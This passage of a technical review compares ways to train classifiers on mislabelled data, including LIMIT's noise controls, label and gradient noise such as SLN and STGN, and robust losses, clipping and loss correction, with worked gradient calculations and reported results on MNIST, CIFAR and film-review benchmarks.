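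Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier with MAE and no auxiliary network. With the full training set, it reached 93.2% accuracy at 80% corruption and 98.1% at 50% corruption. By the same calculation as before, MAE alone reproduced 57% of the best LIMIT version's gain at 80% corruption and half of it at 50% corruption. With 1,000 images and 50% wrong labels, it reproduced only 22%. Changing the loss therefore accounts for much more of the gain than random noise does, but not all of it.

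There is also some direct evidence that LIMIT distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the distance between the predicted and true gradients for each training example to find mislabelled images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Clothing1M. This distance is the length of y − r, so it is large when the auxiliary network confidently disagrees with the label. Noise drawn without regard to the image or its label does not indicate which labels are wrong.

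### How strong was the noise?

The hyperparameter lists in the paper's supplement and in Harutyunyan's thesis give no standard deviation for the noise in the two controls. For LIMIT with sampling, Harutyunyan and his coauthors tried 32 combinations of four standard deviations (0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3) and eight values of β, and chose among them by validation accuracy. They describe no such search for the controls. The natural place to look for the missing value is the project's public code repository, hrayrhar's *limit-label-memorization*. Its release notes recommend the version from the final conference submission for reproducing the experiments.

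The results on clean labels suggest that the authors did not tune the noise separately for each setting. With every label correct, the Gaussian control lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 97.1% on the full training set, more than tripling the error rate, and from 94.3% to 89.5% with 1,000 images. A search that included very weak noise should have avoided almost all of this loss, because training with very weak noise is nearly the same as plain training. For the same reason, a well-tuned control should rarely fall far below the baseline, so the large negative shares may partly reflect a poor choice of noise strength.

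If the controls used the same range of noise strengths as LIMIT, the noise was probably too weak to hide the labels, because even at a standard deviation of 0.3 one noisy gradient nearly always reveals the label. Such noise could still harm learning from correct labels. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on ten logits has a typical length of 0.32. Once the classifier gives the true digit a probability of 0.98, this is about 15 times the length of the gradient from a correct label, but less than a quarter of the length of the gradient from a wrong one. On a single step, the noise therefore obscures the small corrections from correct labels but not the much larger gradients from wrong labels.

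Much stronger noise would hide both kinds of label, but it could also prevent the classifier from learning the digits. Without the standard deviation, we cannot tell which of these problems the controls had.

### Larger datasets and later uses

Harutyunyan and colleagues left both controls out of all their later experiments because the controls did much worse than LIMIT on MNIST. These experiments tested LIMIT on CIFAR-10 with uniform and pair corruption, on CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform corruption, and on Clothing1M, where the label errors are real and depend on the image. On CIFAR-10, LIMIT clearly improved on the standard baselines, especially under uniform corruption. We don't know how the noise controls would have done there. MNIST is a poor guide because plain training already does well on it, finishing less than two points behind the best method at 50% corruption.

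On the harder datasets, LIMIT also had trouble early in training. The auxiliary network's predictions carried little information at that stage, and updates based on them could damage the classifier before it had learned anything useful. A variant that addressed this by starting the auxiliary network as a copy of the best plain cross-entropy model improved the results on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training with MAE failed. The MAE gradient is proportional to the probability that the network gives the training label, which starts at about 0.01 with 100 classes, so learning is very slow. The Laplace version of LIMIT had similar trouble on CIFAR-100 until it used the new starting point.

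This variant makes the source of the gain harder to identify. From the first step, the classifier learns from the predictions of a cross-entropy model chosen by validation accuracy. That model has probably learned the true classes and not yet memorised many wrong labels, so some of the improvement may come from early stopping. A suitable control would train a new classifier on the model's fixed predictions, without the gradient penalty or any further training of the auxiliary network. The LIMIT baselines do not include this control.

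The two LIMIT controls appear to have no published replication. Li (2026) writes in *Gradient Perturbation* that researchers have extensively studied perturbing features, logits and labels, but have done little systematic work on perturbing gradients.

The closest later experiment is in *STGN* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which does not refer to LIMIT. They trained BERT, a language model, to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. They used the SST-5 dataset, which has 8,544 training sentences, and corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels uniformly. Their method, STGN, adds noise to the gradient with respect to the logits, as the LIMIT controls do, but adjusts the strength for each sentence. After every epoch, it increases the noise on sentences that look mislabelled and reduces it on the others. A sentence looks mislabelled if its loss is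 high compared with the rest of its batch, or if the network has often gone from classifying it correctly to classifying it incorrectly.

Wu and colleagues compared STGN with noise of one constant strength for all sentences, also added to the logit gradient. They included constant noise as a competing method, but it works well as a control because it keeps the noise and removes the attempt to tell right labels from wrong ones. The match is imperfect because STGN also draws its noise from a uniform distribution, to avoid the very large values that a Gaussian sometimes produces, and divides that noise by the predicted class probabilities.

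Unlike the LIMIT table, the results allow a comparison of peak accuracy with late accuracy, which here is the average over the last five of ten epochs.

| Wrong labels | Measure | Plain training | Constant logit-gradient noise | STGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Peak | 51.2% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| 20% | Late | 48.6% | 47.0% | 50.4% |
| 40% | Peak | 49.4% | 47.1% | 49.5% |
| 40% | Late | 41.4% | 43.3% | 47.5% |
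| 60% | Peak | 40.3% | 36.9% | 43.0% |
| 60% | Late | 30.6% | 29.1% | 39.1% |

Constant noise lowered peak accuracy at every corruption rate. It improved late accuracy only at 40% corruption, where it reproduced 31% of STGN's gain. This is consistent with the LIMIT result and extends it to another kind of data and a much larger network. Even late in training, constant noise on the logit gradient was a poor substitute for the selective method, which partly answers the question LIMIT left open.

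Other kinds of injected noise have done better. In an experiment with noisy CIFAR-10 images, *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* reported that randomly flipping labels during training gave higher test accuracy than plain gradient descent. The noise there was in the images, not the labels, so the result does not contradict the LIMIT controls. But Wu and colleagues also added constant noise to the gradient with respect to BERT's weights, using the same corrupted labels, and accuracy late in training was higher than with plain training at all three corruption rates.

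## Does it matter where in training the noise is added?

It matters where the noise is added. In the BERT experiments of Wu and colleagues, adding noise to the weight gradient worked better than adding it to the logit gradient. A third option, stochastic label noise (SLN), adds fresh Gaussian noise to the labels. The network transforms each kind of noise differently before it reaches the weights. Some kinds also steer training towards simpler or less confident solutions, so they can help for reasons that have little to do with hiding labels.

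### Three ways to add noise

In plain training, backpropagation computes the weight gradient for one image as Jᵀ(p − y), where p − y is the gradient with respect to the logits and J is the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each weight. In the formulas below, ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian draws, and σ sets the strength of the noise.

- Parameter-gradient noise uses Jᵀ(p − y) + σε, with one draw for each weight.
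- Logit-gradient noise uses Jᵀ(p − y + σε), with one draw for each class.
- SLN uses the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, but with y + σε as the label and one draw for each class.

Wu and colleagues trace parameter-gradient noise to a 2015 paper by Neelakantan and colleagues, *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*.

SLN's noise passes through the loss before it reaches the logits. For any list of label values ỹ, cross-entropy is −Σ ỹₖ log pₖ, and its gradient with respect to the logits is (Σ ỹₖ)p − ỹ. An ordinary label adds up to 1, which gives p − y. The noisy label y + σε adds up to 1 + σs, where s is the sum of the draws in ε. Substituting it gives

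logit gradient under SLN = p − y + σ(sp − ε)

For the cat picture wrongly labelled dog, p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and y = (0, 1, 0). With σ = 0.5 and draws of (1, −0.4, 0.2), SLN changes the label to (0.5, 0.8, 0.1) and the gradient from (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) to (0.48, −0.52, 0.04). Logit-gradient noise with the same draws changes the gradient to (1.2, −1, 0.2). The gradient's entries sum to zero both without noise and under SLN, but they sum to 0.4 under logit-gradient noise, so part of that noise shifts all three logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities.

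### How the noise spreads over the weights

All three kinds of noise average to zero, so none of them changes the average gradient at a given set of weights. They differ in their covariance, which describes how large the noise is on each weight and how the noise on one weight is related to the noise on another. For one image and c classes, with **1** for a column of ones and I for the identity matrix, the covariances are:

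| Noise | Covariance over the weights |
|---|---|
| Parameter-gradient noise | σ²I |
| Logit-gradient noise | σ²JᵀJ |
| SLN | σ²Jᵀ(I − p**1**ᵀ − **1**pᵀ + c·ppᵀ)J |

Parameter-gradient noise is spherical, meaning that it has the same variance on every weight, whatever the network has learned. The other two covariances contain J, which changes as the network trains. Under these, a weight receives more noise the more strongly it affects the logits, and hardly any if it hardly affects them. SLN's covariance also contains the network's predictions, p.

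These differences affect how well the noise hides a label. With ten classes, changing the label of one image can move its gradient in only nine independent directions. Parameter-gradient noise spreads over as many directions as there are weights, so in a network with 669,706 weights, like the one Baygorrea and Gomes trained on MNIST, only about 0.001% of the noise's variance falls in those nine. Parameter-gradient noise strong enough to hide the label would therefore disturb the rest of the network far more than it disturbed the label's contribution.

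SLN hides a label at least as well as logit-gradient noise of the same strength. The gradient under SLN depends on the label only through y + σε, and an observer who knows p can recover an equally noisy copy of the label from the noisy logit gradient. If hiding labels were all that mattered, we would expect the two to perform similarly at the same σ.

### Why SLN discourages confidence

Under SLN, the noise on the logit gradient of a class with probability pₖ has variance σ²(c·pₖ² − 2pₖ + 1). The table applies this formula to ten classes, with the nine less likely classes sharing the remaining probability equally. The figures are this report's own calculations.

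| Probability of the favoured class | Noise variance on that class | Total over all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (uniform prediction) | 0.9σ² | 9σ² |
| 0.5 | 2.5σ² | 10.8σ² |
| 0.9 | 7.3σ² | 16.1σ² |
| 1 (fully confident) | 9σ² | 18σ² |

Logit-gradient noise has variance σ² on each class and 10σ² in total, however confident the network is. At a uniform prediction, it matches SLN's noise except that it also shifts all the logits equally, which doesn't change the prediction. As the network becomes confident, SLN's variance on the favoured class rises tenfold. This stronger noise keeps disturbing confident predictions, and training tends to drift towards weights where the noise is weaker. SLN therefore penalises confidence even though it adds no such penalty to the average loss.

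Wu and colleagues also conclude that SLN prevents overconfidence, but they attribute this to division by small probabilities. The noise stays bounded as the probabilities of the other classes approach zero, contrary to what their explanation suggests, because the derivative of each probability shrinks in proportion to the probability itself. For ten classes, the total variance never exceeds 18σ².

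The variance formula depends on the prediction but not the label, so for a given prediction, SLN adds the same amount of noise whether the label is right or wrong. This limits the model's confidence in both. When Wu and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews with 40% of the labels wrong, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 greatly reduced memorisation of the wrong labels but also hindered learning from the right ones.

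### Noise that finds a sparse answer

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) explains how noise that depends on the weights can lead training to a particular solution. Its simplest example is a single weight that starts at 1 and moves at random. Suppose each step adds or subtracts half of the weight's current value. One step up and one step down then multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so after ten of each it is about 0.06. The average over many runs stays at 1 because a few runs climb very high (20 steps up would give 3,325), but nearly every run approaches zero. If each step were instead Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, whatever the size of the weight, the weight would not tend toward any particular value, and after 20 steps it would typically be about 2.2 from its starting point.

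They then prove a similar result for a small regression model that has d weights vₖ and predicts Σ vₖ²xₖ from the inputs xₖ. The true solution is sparse, with a few weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The model has far more weights than training examples, so many wrong settings also fit the data perfectly. At each step, label noise adds or subtracts a fixed amount δ from one training label. The noise moves each weight by an amount proportional to its current size, as in the random walk, so weights near zero tend to stay there.

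The proof follows training through three stages:

1. With a high learning rate, the noise shrinks every weight to at most 1/d, even if the weights started out large.
2. With a lower learning rate, the gradient outweighs the noise on the weights that should be 1, and they grow. On the others, the noise outweighs the gradient and they keep shrinking.
3. With a still lower learning rate, all the weights settle close to their true values.

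If r of the true weights are nonzero, about r² training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for training to recover the true weights to any chosen accuracy with a probability of at least 0.9.

Without noise, gradient descent from large starting weights quickly finds a nearby perfect fit, which uses many weights and generalises poorly. Spherical Gaussian noise does not correct this. HaoChen and colleagues prove that when all the true weights are zero and there are at most d/3 examples, the weights never settle into a stable distribution. The true solution lies in the flattest part of the loss, but there are so many other perfect fits, only slightly less flat, that the noise moves the weights towards those instead.

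Both results depend on an idealised setting. The label noise has to be at least of order d² times the square of the starting weights, where d is the number of weights. For 100 weights that all start at 1, this means noise of around 10,000 on labels of around 1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The result that Gaussian noise fails also depends on having no weight decay. With even a small penalty on large weights, the weights would have a stable distribution, though not necessarily one centred on the sparse solution. Most importantly, the theorem does not cover label corruption, because the original training labels in this model are correct.

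HaoChen and colleagues also tested both kinds of noise on a real network, VGG19, trained on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training computes each gradient from a small random batch of images, which adds noise that depends on the weights. Larger batches have less of this noise, and they gave worse results in this experiment. Adding label noise to large-batch training improved validation error by around 15% and matched the small-batch result. Spherical Gaussian noise improved it by only about 2%, even at its best strength. As a control for label noise, Gaussian noise reproduced about 13% of the gain.

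The sparse model uses squared error, so adding noise to the label has the same effect as adding it to the gradient at the model's output. Wu and colleagues therefore take the theorem to support logit-gradient noise as well as SLN. The two kinds of noise differ under cross-entropy, as the variances above show, so the theorem supports both methods there only by analogy.

### Label-noise gradient descent

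*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of theory from regression to classification. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the useful part of an input with the random part. Each input in the paper's model has two patches. One contains a fixed pattern whose sign gives the class, and the other contains random numbers unrelated to the class. A network can fit the training labels by learning the pattern or by memorising each example's random patch.

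Their algorithm flips each training label with a small probability at every step, independently of earlier steps. They compare it with plain gradient descent in a two-layer convolutional network whose second layer stays fixed. The proof assumes that the inputs have many more than n² dimensions, where n is the number of examples, and that the signal-to-noise ratio is at most of order 1/√n. It also requires small starting weights and a flipping rate high enough to make the number of flips predictable but low enough that they don't overwhelm the true labels.

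Under these conditions, plain gradient descent can make the training loss arbitrarily small, but it still gets at least 24% of test examples wrong. With label flipping, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²), where d is the input dimension and C is a constant. This error becomes very small when d is much larger than n².

Each example has its own random patch, so flipping the example's label reverses the update that was memorising the patch. All the examples share the pattern, and at a low flipping rate the unflipped labels still reinforce it. At first, the network both learns the pattern and memorises the random patches at an exponential rate, despite the flips. The flips stop memorisation from growing only later, so the network needs more steps to reach good test accuracy than plain gradient descent needs to fit its training set.

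Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 200 artificial training examples with 2,000 dimensions per patch and a flipping rate of 10%. Plain gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero but performed poorly on test data. With flipping, the loss stayed around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily. In further runs with 100 to 700 examples and signal-to-noise ratios from 0.03 to 0.10, flipping reached perfect test accuracy over a wider range of settings than plain gradient descent did.

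Label flipping also differs from SLN in that it changes an example's average label. At a flipping rate of 10%, the label averages 0.9 for the example's own class and 0.1 for the other. Training on those averages directly is called label smoothing, a common way to discourage confident predictions. Some of the benefit of flipping could therefore come from smoothing, although Huang and colleagues point out that two methods with the same average labels can still train differently.

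Other theoretical work links label noise to different kinds of simplicity. Xiong and colleagues (2023) studied squared loss with label noise that averages to zero, and found that training favours solutions whose outputs change little when the weights change. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) attributes an effect of label noise to oscillation in the network's second layer. This oscillation moves training from the "lazy" regime, where weights stay close to their starting values, to the "rich" regime, where the network learns new features. HaoChen and colleagues also found that label noise helped their model escape the lazy regime.

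These theories describe different mechanisms in simplified models, and most assume squared loss or correct original labels. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether their result holds for deeper networks and for Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. The theories give good reasons to expect that label noise can help, but they can't predict by how much for a large network trained on wrong labels.

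### Tests on wrong labels

In *Noise against noise*, Pengfei Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on wrong labels and found that SLN reduced the harm they caused, while noise applied directly to the model's parameters did not. SLN also improved other robust methods that select examples or correct labels. The researchers suggest that SLN may prevent overconfidence and help training leave sharp minima, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss.

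The settings in *re-sln*, an independent reimplementation, give a sense of how strong the noise was. It compares the paper's σ values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 on 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, whose labels also contain errors. For 40% uniform corruption, its example commands train for 300 epochs with σ = 1 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.2 on CIFAR-100. For Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with naturally occurring label errors, they use σ = 0.5.

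A strength of 1 is more than three times the highest value Harutyunyan and colleagues tried for LIMIT's own sampling, so their controls may not have included noise this strong.

Even at σ = 1, SLN doesn't hide labels for long. The noise is redrawn at each visit to an image, so over 300 visits it averages out to the equivalent of a single visit at about σ = 0.06. If SLN still protects a network at the end of such a run, hiding the labels can't be the whole reason. SLN's effect on confidence is a more likely explanation.

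Wu and colleagues' film-review results are hard to reconcile with the finding that parameter noise does not help. Parameter-gradient noise came within about one point of SLN's late accuracy at all three corruption rates, and beat logit-gradient noise by 2.6 to 5.7 points.

The optimiser may explain some of this disagreement. Wu and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Constant noise makes the gradients look larger, so Adam takes smaller steps along the true gradient, especially for weights whose gradients are small. This could slow memorisation much as a lower learning rate would. The theory of HaoChen and colleagues uses plain gradient descent, where noise doesn't have this effect. A control that lowered Adam's learning rate without adding noise would test this explanation. The disagreement may also arise because BERT had already learned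 useful features before this training began and trained on the reviews for only ten epochs.

Random labels can also help when they are given to extra images. In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) added images that belong to none of the classes and gave them random labels that change during training. These images are meant to use up some of the spare capacity that the network might otherwise use to memorise wrong labels. Adding them improved many existing robust methods on benchmarks with several kinds of label noise, and made the network better at recognising inputs from outside its classes.

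Unlike SLN, the noise from these extra images leaves the original labels unchanged, so it can't hide any of them, yet it still improves robustness. Wei and colleagues describe it as random in direction, free of conflict with the original training examples, and biased, so it changes the average gradient, which SLN does not. A study that used it as a control would test the effects of extra images and less confident predictions, not the effect of discarding label information.

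In *NCSAM*, Xu and Pang (2026) combined simulated label noise with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. They argue from theory that carefully chosen label noise improves both generalisation and robustness to wrong labels. The injected noise is the treatment here, as it is in *Noise against noise*.

### When a control is also a treatment

The same noise can be a control in one study and a treatment in another. Harutyunyan and colleagues used logit-gradient noise as a control for LIMIT, while HaoChen and colleagues analysed a closely related kind of noise because it can improve generalisation. They used spherical noise on the weights as the weak comparison, but it did better than logit-gradient noise in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

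Logit-gradient noise could have helped in two ways, by hiding labels and by steering training towards simpler solutions, but it still fell far short of LIMIT on MNIST. If the noise was strong enough and well tuned, this is better evidence against noise as the explanation for LIMIT's robustness than a failure of spherical noise would have been.

If the controls had matched LIMIT, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the noise might have worked by discarding label information or by favouring solutions with smaller weights or flatter minima. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by measuring the network's confidence and its training accuracy on right and wrong labels, for each kind of noise at its best strength. If two kinds of noise hid labels equally well but led to different test accuracy, that would show that something besides lost information affects the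 result.

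## How do loss-based defences compare with random noise?

Loss-based defences reduce the influence of labels to which the network gives a low probability. These include most of the wrong labels once the network has learned the true classes. Random noise that averages to zero leaves each label's average influence unchanged. This difference doesn't always show up in accuracy. When Wu and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews with 40% of the labels wrong, constant noise on the weight gradient did as well late in training as a widely used robust loss, but its peak accuracy was lower.

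### How a robust loss weakens wrong labels

Let p_y be the probability that the network assigns to an example's training label, right or wrong. Cross-entropy weights the example by 1 − p_y, which measures how strongly the example influences the network's training.

Mean absolute error (MAE), which the Laplace version of LIMIT uses, equals 2(1 − p_y). It never exceeds 2, while cross-entropy grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE), which Zhang and Sabuncu introduced in 2018, lies between the two. Its parameter q runs from 0 to 1. GCE approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals half of MAE, 1 − p_y, at q = 1.

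All three losses depend only on p_y, whose own gradient with respect to the logits is p_y(y − p). The chain rule then gives their gradients:

- Cross-entropy, −log p_y, has the gradient p − y.
- GCE, (1 − p_y^q)/q, has the gradient p_y^q (p − y).
- MAE, 1 − p_y, has the gradient p_y (p − y).

GCE and MAE thus keep the direction of the cross-entropy gradient and multiply its length by p_y^q and p_y respectively. Suppose a network trained on ten classes gives one image's correct label a probability of 0.9 and another image's wrong label a probability of 0.02. The table compares the two images' gradients under these losses and under clipping and forward correction, which the next sections explain.

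| Training method | Multiplier on the cross-entropy gradient | Pull of the correct label | Pull of the wrong label | Wrong / correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.100 | 0.980 | 9.8 |
| Cross-entropy with zero-mean noise, on average | 1 | 0.100 | 0.980 | 9.8 |
| Forward correction, 40% uniform corruption | 0.92 and 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.196 | 2.1 |
| Clipped cross-entropy, threshold 10 | 1 and 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.196 | 2.0 |
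| GCE, q = 0.7 | p_y^0.7 | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.7 |
| MAE | p_y | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.2 |

If 40% of the training labels were wrong and every example looked like one of these two, the wrong labels would contribute 6.5 times as much gradient as the right ones under cross-entropy, a little less than half as much under GCE, and about a seventh as much under MAE.

### Where the selectivity comes from

These losses are not given any information about which labels are wrong. At the start of training, a ten-class network gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so MAE shrinks all the gradients equally. The losses become selective only once the network has begun to learn the true classes.

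Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, explain how the difference builds up. They describe each example by its margin, the logit of the training label minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. The label's predicted probability, p_y, rises with the margin and equals 0.5 when the margin is zero. Under cross-entropy, an example's weight is 1 − p_y, so the examples the network fits worst always get the most weight. Under MAE, the weight is p_y(1 − p_y), which peaks at p_y = 0.5. Untrained networks start below this peak, where a larger margin means a larger weight. Correctly labelled examples have more in common, so their margins improve first, which raises their weights and speeds up their learning further. Wrongly labelled examples improve more slowly, and as the network generalises from the correct ones, their margins and weights fall.

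In this sense a robust loss works as a curriculum, a schedule that sets how much each example counts at each stage of training. Ou and Zhang tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors by dividing the average weight of correctly labelled examples by that of mislabelled ones. The ratio was 0.53 for cross-entropy, 0.72 for GCE and 1.32 for MAE, and accuracy was 28.5, 21.9 and 10.4 points lower, respectively, than with clean labels. A higher ratio did not always go with a smaller drop. A loss called AGCE had a ratio of 1.28, but its accuracy still fell by 21.7 points.

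An older argument for MAE concerns the loss function's minimum. Adding 1 − p_i over all k classes always gives k − 1, whatever the network predicts, and researchers call a loss with such a constant sum symmetric. Under uniform corruption at rate η, the expected MAE on an image is then

(1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × (MAE on the true label) + η

With ten classes and 40% corruption, the expected loss on the corrupted labels is 0.56 times the clean loss plus 0.4. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't move the minimum, so the best possible classifier is the same with or without the wrong labels. This argument doesn't apply to cross-entropy, because its losses summed over all the classes aren't constant.

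The argument does not cover the path to the minimum, or a network large enough to memorise its training set. Ou and Zhang trained a network on corrupted MNIST with MAE at a constant learning rate, and after enough epochs it overfitted the wrong labels. This may be because a robust loss is most selective in the middle of training and loses some of that selectivity as the network becomes certain of the right labels. Once the probability of the correct label in the example above reaches 0.99, its pull under MAE falls to 0.0099, half that of the wrong label at 0.02. Under GCE with q = 0.7, the wrong label then pulls 6.4 times as hard as the correct one.

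### Clipping the gradient

Engineers often keep training stable by clipping gradients, which means shortening any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ. Clipping the weight gradient does little against wrong labels, according to work by Menon and colleagues (2020) summarised in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In a linear model, it amounts to clipping the gradient at the logits, and badly fitted examples can still contribute gradients as large as the threshold allows.

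Menon and colleagues instead clipped the gradient with respect to the predicted probability. For cross-entropy this gradient has length 1/p_y, which is 1.1 for a label with probability 0.9 and 50 for one with probability 0.02. Clipping it is equivalent to a new loss, the partially Huberised cross-entropy:

- If p_y is above 1/τ, the loss is the usual −log p_y.
- If p_y is 1/τ or lower, the loss is 1 + log τ − τp_y, a straight line.

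Clipping multiplies the cross-entropy gradient at the logits by τp_y or 1, whichever is smaller. With τ = 10, a label with a predicted probability above 0.1 keeps its full gradient, and a label with a probability of 0.02 keeps a fifth of it. With τ = 1, the loss is exactly MAE.

Gradients change a great deal during training, but a fixed clipping threshold has to suit all of it. Ye and colleagues instead recalculate the threshold at every step. They fit two bell curves to the cross-entropy losses of the training examples and treat the examples belonging to the curve with the lower mean as correctly labelled. They then search for the threshold at which the average clipped gradient of the other group exceeds that of the correctly labelled group by a chosen ratio. They limit the ratio because the search could otherwise clip almost everything and stop the network from learning.

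On CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform label corruption, plain cross-entropy averaged 51.6% accuracy over the last ten epochs, compared with 84.6% for a fixed threshold and 85.2% for the adjusted one. The adjustment made a much larger difference when the label errors depended on the image. In that case, accuracy was 60.4% with plain cross-entropy, 44.2% with the fixed threshold and 78.3% with the adjusted one.

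Ye and colleagues also prove that under uniform corruption, the classifier that minimises the clipped loss on noisy data has an extra clean loss of at most log τ / (1 − ηk/(k − 1)). This guarantee is only useful when the threshold τ is low. With ten classes, 40% corruption and τ = 10, the bound is 4.1, but the clipped loss can't exceed 3.3.

Logit clipping limits the length of the logit vector, which keeps every probability away from 0 and 1. The limit applies before the label enters the calculation, so it restrains confidence in right and wrong labels alike. In this respect it resembles SLN more than MAE. It may still help indirectly, because correctly labelled examples never reach a probability of 1, so they keep contributing to the gradient.

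### Modelling the corruption itself

Forward correction keeps the cross-entropy loss but adjusts the network's predictions for label noise before computing it. It needs a table T, in which T_ij is the chance that an image of class i receives the label j. The network predicts a probability for each true class, and multiplying these probabilities by T gives the probability of each training label. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the label the image was given.

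The cat picture wrongly labelled dog has p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with 40% uniform corruption over three classes. The chance of seeing the label dog is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28, half of which comes from the possibility of a mislabelled cat. Subtracting the class probabilities given that label, (0.5, 0.43, 0.07), from p gives the gradient, (0.2, −0.23, 0.03). Plain cross-entropy would give (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), so the correction reduces the pull towards dog by more than two thirds.

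Under uniform corruption, forward correction only rescales the cross-entropy gradient, as MAE does. Under pair corruption, it can also use information about which classes are confused with each other, which a function of p_y alone can't. If the transition matrix T shows that cats often receive the label dog but trucks never do, the label dog counts as possible evidence for cat and as evidence against truck. However, Hu and Ma (2026) point out in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* that loss correction depends heavily on an accurate estimate of the corruption.

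The determinant-based loss DMI (Xu, Cao, Kong and Wang, 2019) avoids estimating T, the matrix of probabilities that each true class receives each label. The loss is −log |det U|, where U is a square table of how often each predicted class occurs with each training label. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, corruption multiplies U by T. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so corruption adds the same constant to every classifier's loss.

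For example, with two balanced classes, a perfect classifier has a determinant of 0.25 on clean labels, and one with 10% errors has 0.20. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplies both by 0.6, giving 0.15 and 0.12, so the perfect classifier still has the lower loss.

DMI has its own practical limitations. Exchanging the names of two classes changes only the sign of the determinant, so the loss is the same for a good classifier and one that consistently swaps cats and dogs. Training therefore has to start from a network that already matches names to classes roughly correctly. The determinant is also zero whenever a batch contains fewer examples than there are classes. And the argument fails for instance-dependent corruption, where no single T describes the errors. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared LIMIT with MAE, forward correction and DMI, as well as with their noise controls.

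### What noise does to the same two labels

At any given prediction, the wrong label in the table still has 9.8 times as much influence on the training step as the correct one, on average, when zero-mean noise is added. Stronger noise makes individual steps vary more but doesn't change this ratio.

Noise can still change the ratio indirectly by changing the predictions. If it keeps the network less confident, so that correct labels stay at a probability of 0.7 and wrong ones at 0.1, the pulls under cross-entropy are 0.3 and 0.9, a ratio of only 3. This is probably how SLN protects a network, since its noise grows with confidence. A noise control can therefore be somewhat selective in effect even though it isn't designed to be, and measuring p_y separately for right and wrong labels would show how selective it is.

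### What selectivity costs

A low p_y can mean that the label is wrong or that the image is hard. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual cat may also have a p_y of 0.02, which gives it a weight of 0.98 under cross-entropy, 0.063 under GCE and 0.020 under MAE. The network then learns that photograph about 15 times more slowly under GCE and 50 times more slowly under MAE than under cross-entropy. Zero-mean noise doesn't cause this slowdown, because it leaves the average gradient from a hard example unchanged.

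With many classes, every example is hard at the start. Ou and Zhang show the effect of this on clean labels. On CIFAR-10, MAE reached 91.9% test accuracy and cross-entropy 93.0%. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy reached 71.0%, GCE 70.1% and MAE 9.9%. MAE's training accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 10.3%, so the network failed to fit even the training set. Over the whole run, the average weight of an example was about 300 times smaller under MAE than under cross-entropy.

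They trace the failure to the starting margins. If the logits of an untrained network are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1, the expected margin for a large number of classes k is about −log(k − 1) − 0.5. It is roughly −2.6 for ten classes, where the MAE weight is 0.064, and −5.1 for a hundred, where the weight is 0.006. With the smaller weight, the learning rate decays to nothing before the margins have risen enough to increase the weight much.

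Rescaling the margin before calculating the weight, so that the starting point no longer depends on the number of classes, was the remedy that worked best. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform corruption, it raised MAE's accuracy from 1.3% to 60.6%, compared with 39.9% for cross-entropy in an earlier paper. On clean labels, it raised MAE's accuracy from 3.7% to 71.0%. In a single run on 400 classes of WebVision, a set of web-search images, MAE's accuracy rose from 0.25% to 71.9%, slightly above cross-entropy's 70.2%. MAE's failure with many classes therefore comes mostly from the position of the bell-shaped weighting curve, which experimenters can correct.

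Wrong labels with a high p_y are harder to handle. If labellers often mark closed-top 4s as 9s, the network may give the label 9 a probability of 0.4 on such an image, and MAE then gives the mistake a weight of 0.24, almost the maximum of 0.25. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ye and colleagues, MAE reached 15.7% accuracy under instance-dependent corruption, compared with 60.4% for plain cross-entropy. GCE did better there, at 66.8%, but when the corruption was asymmetric, meaning that the wrong label depended on the true class, it reached 59.9%, compared with 76.2% for cross-entropy.

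### A direct comparison on film reviews

In their BERT experiment, Wu and colleagues compare constant noise, a robust loss and STGN's selective noise on the same corrupted labels. STGN uses two signs of a wrong label, a high loss and repeated forgetting, and turns each into a signal of +1 for a suspect sentence or −1 for a trusted one. At 40% corruption, the loss signal is +1 for the 40% of sentences in a batch with the highest losses. The forgetting signal is +1 for sentences the network has forgotten more than a set number of times.

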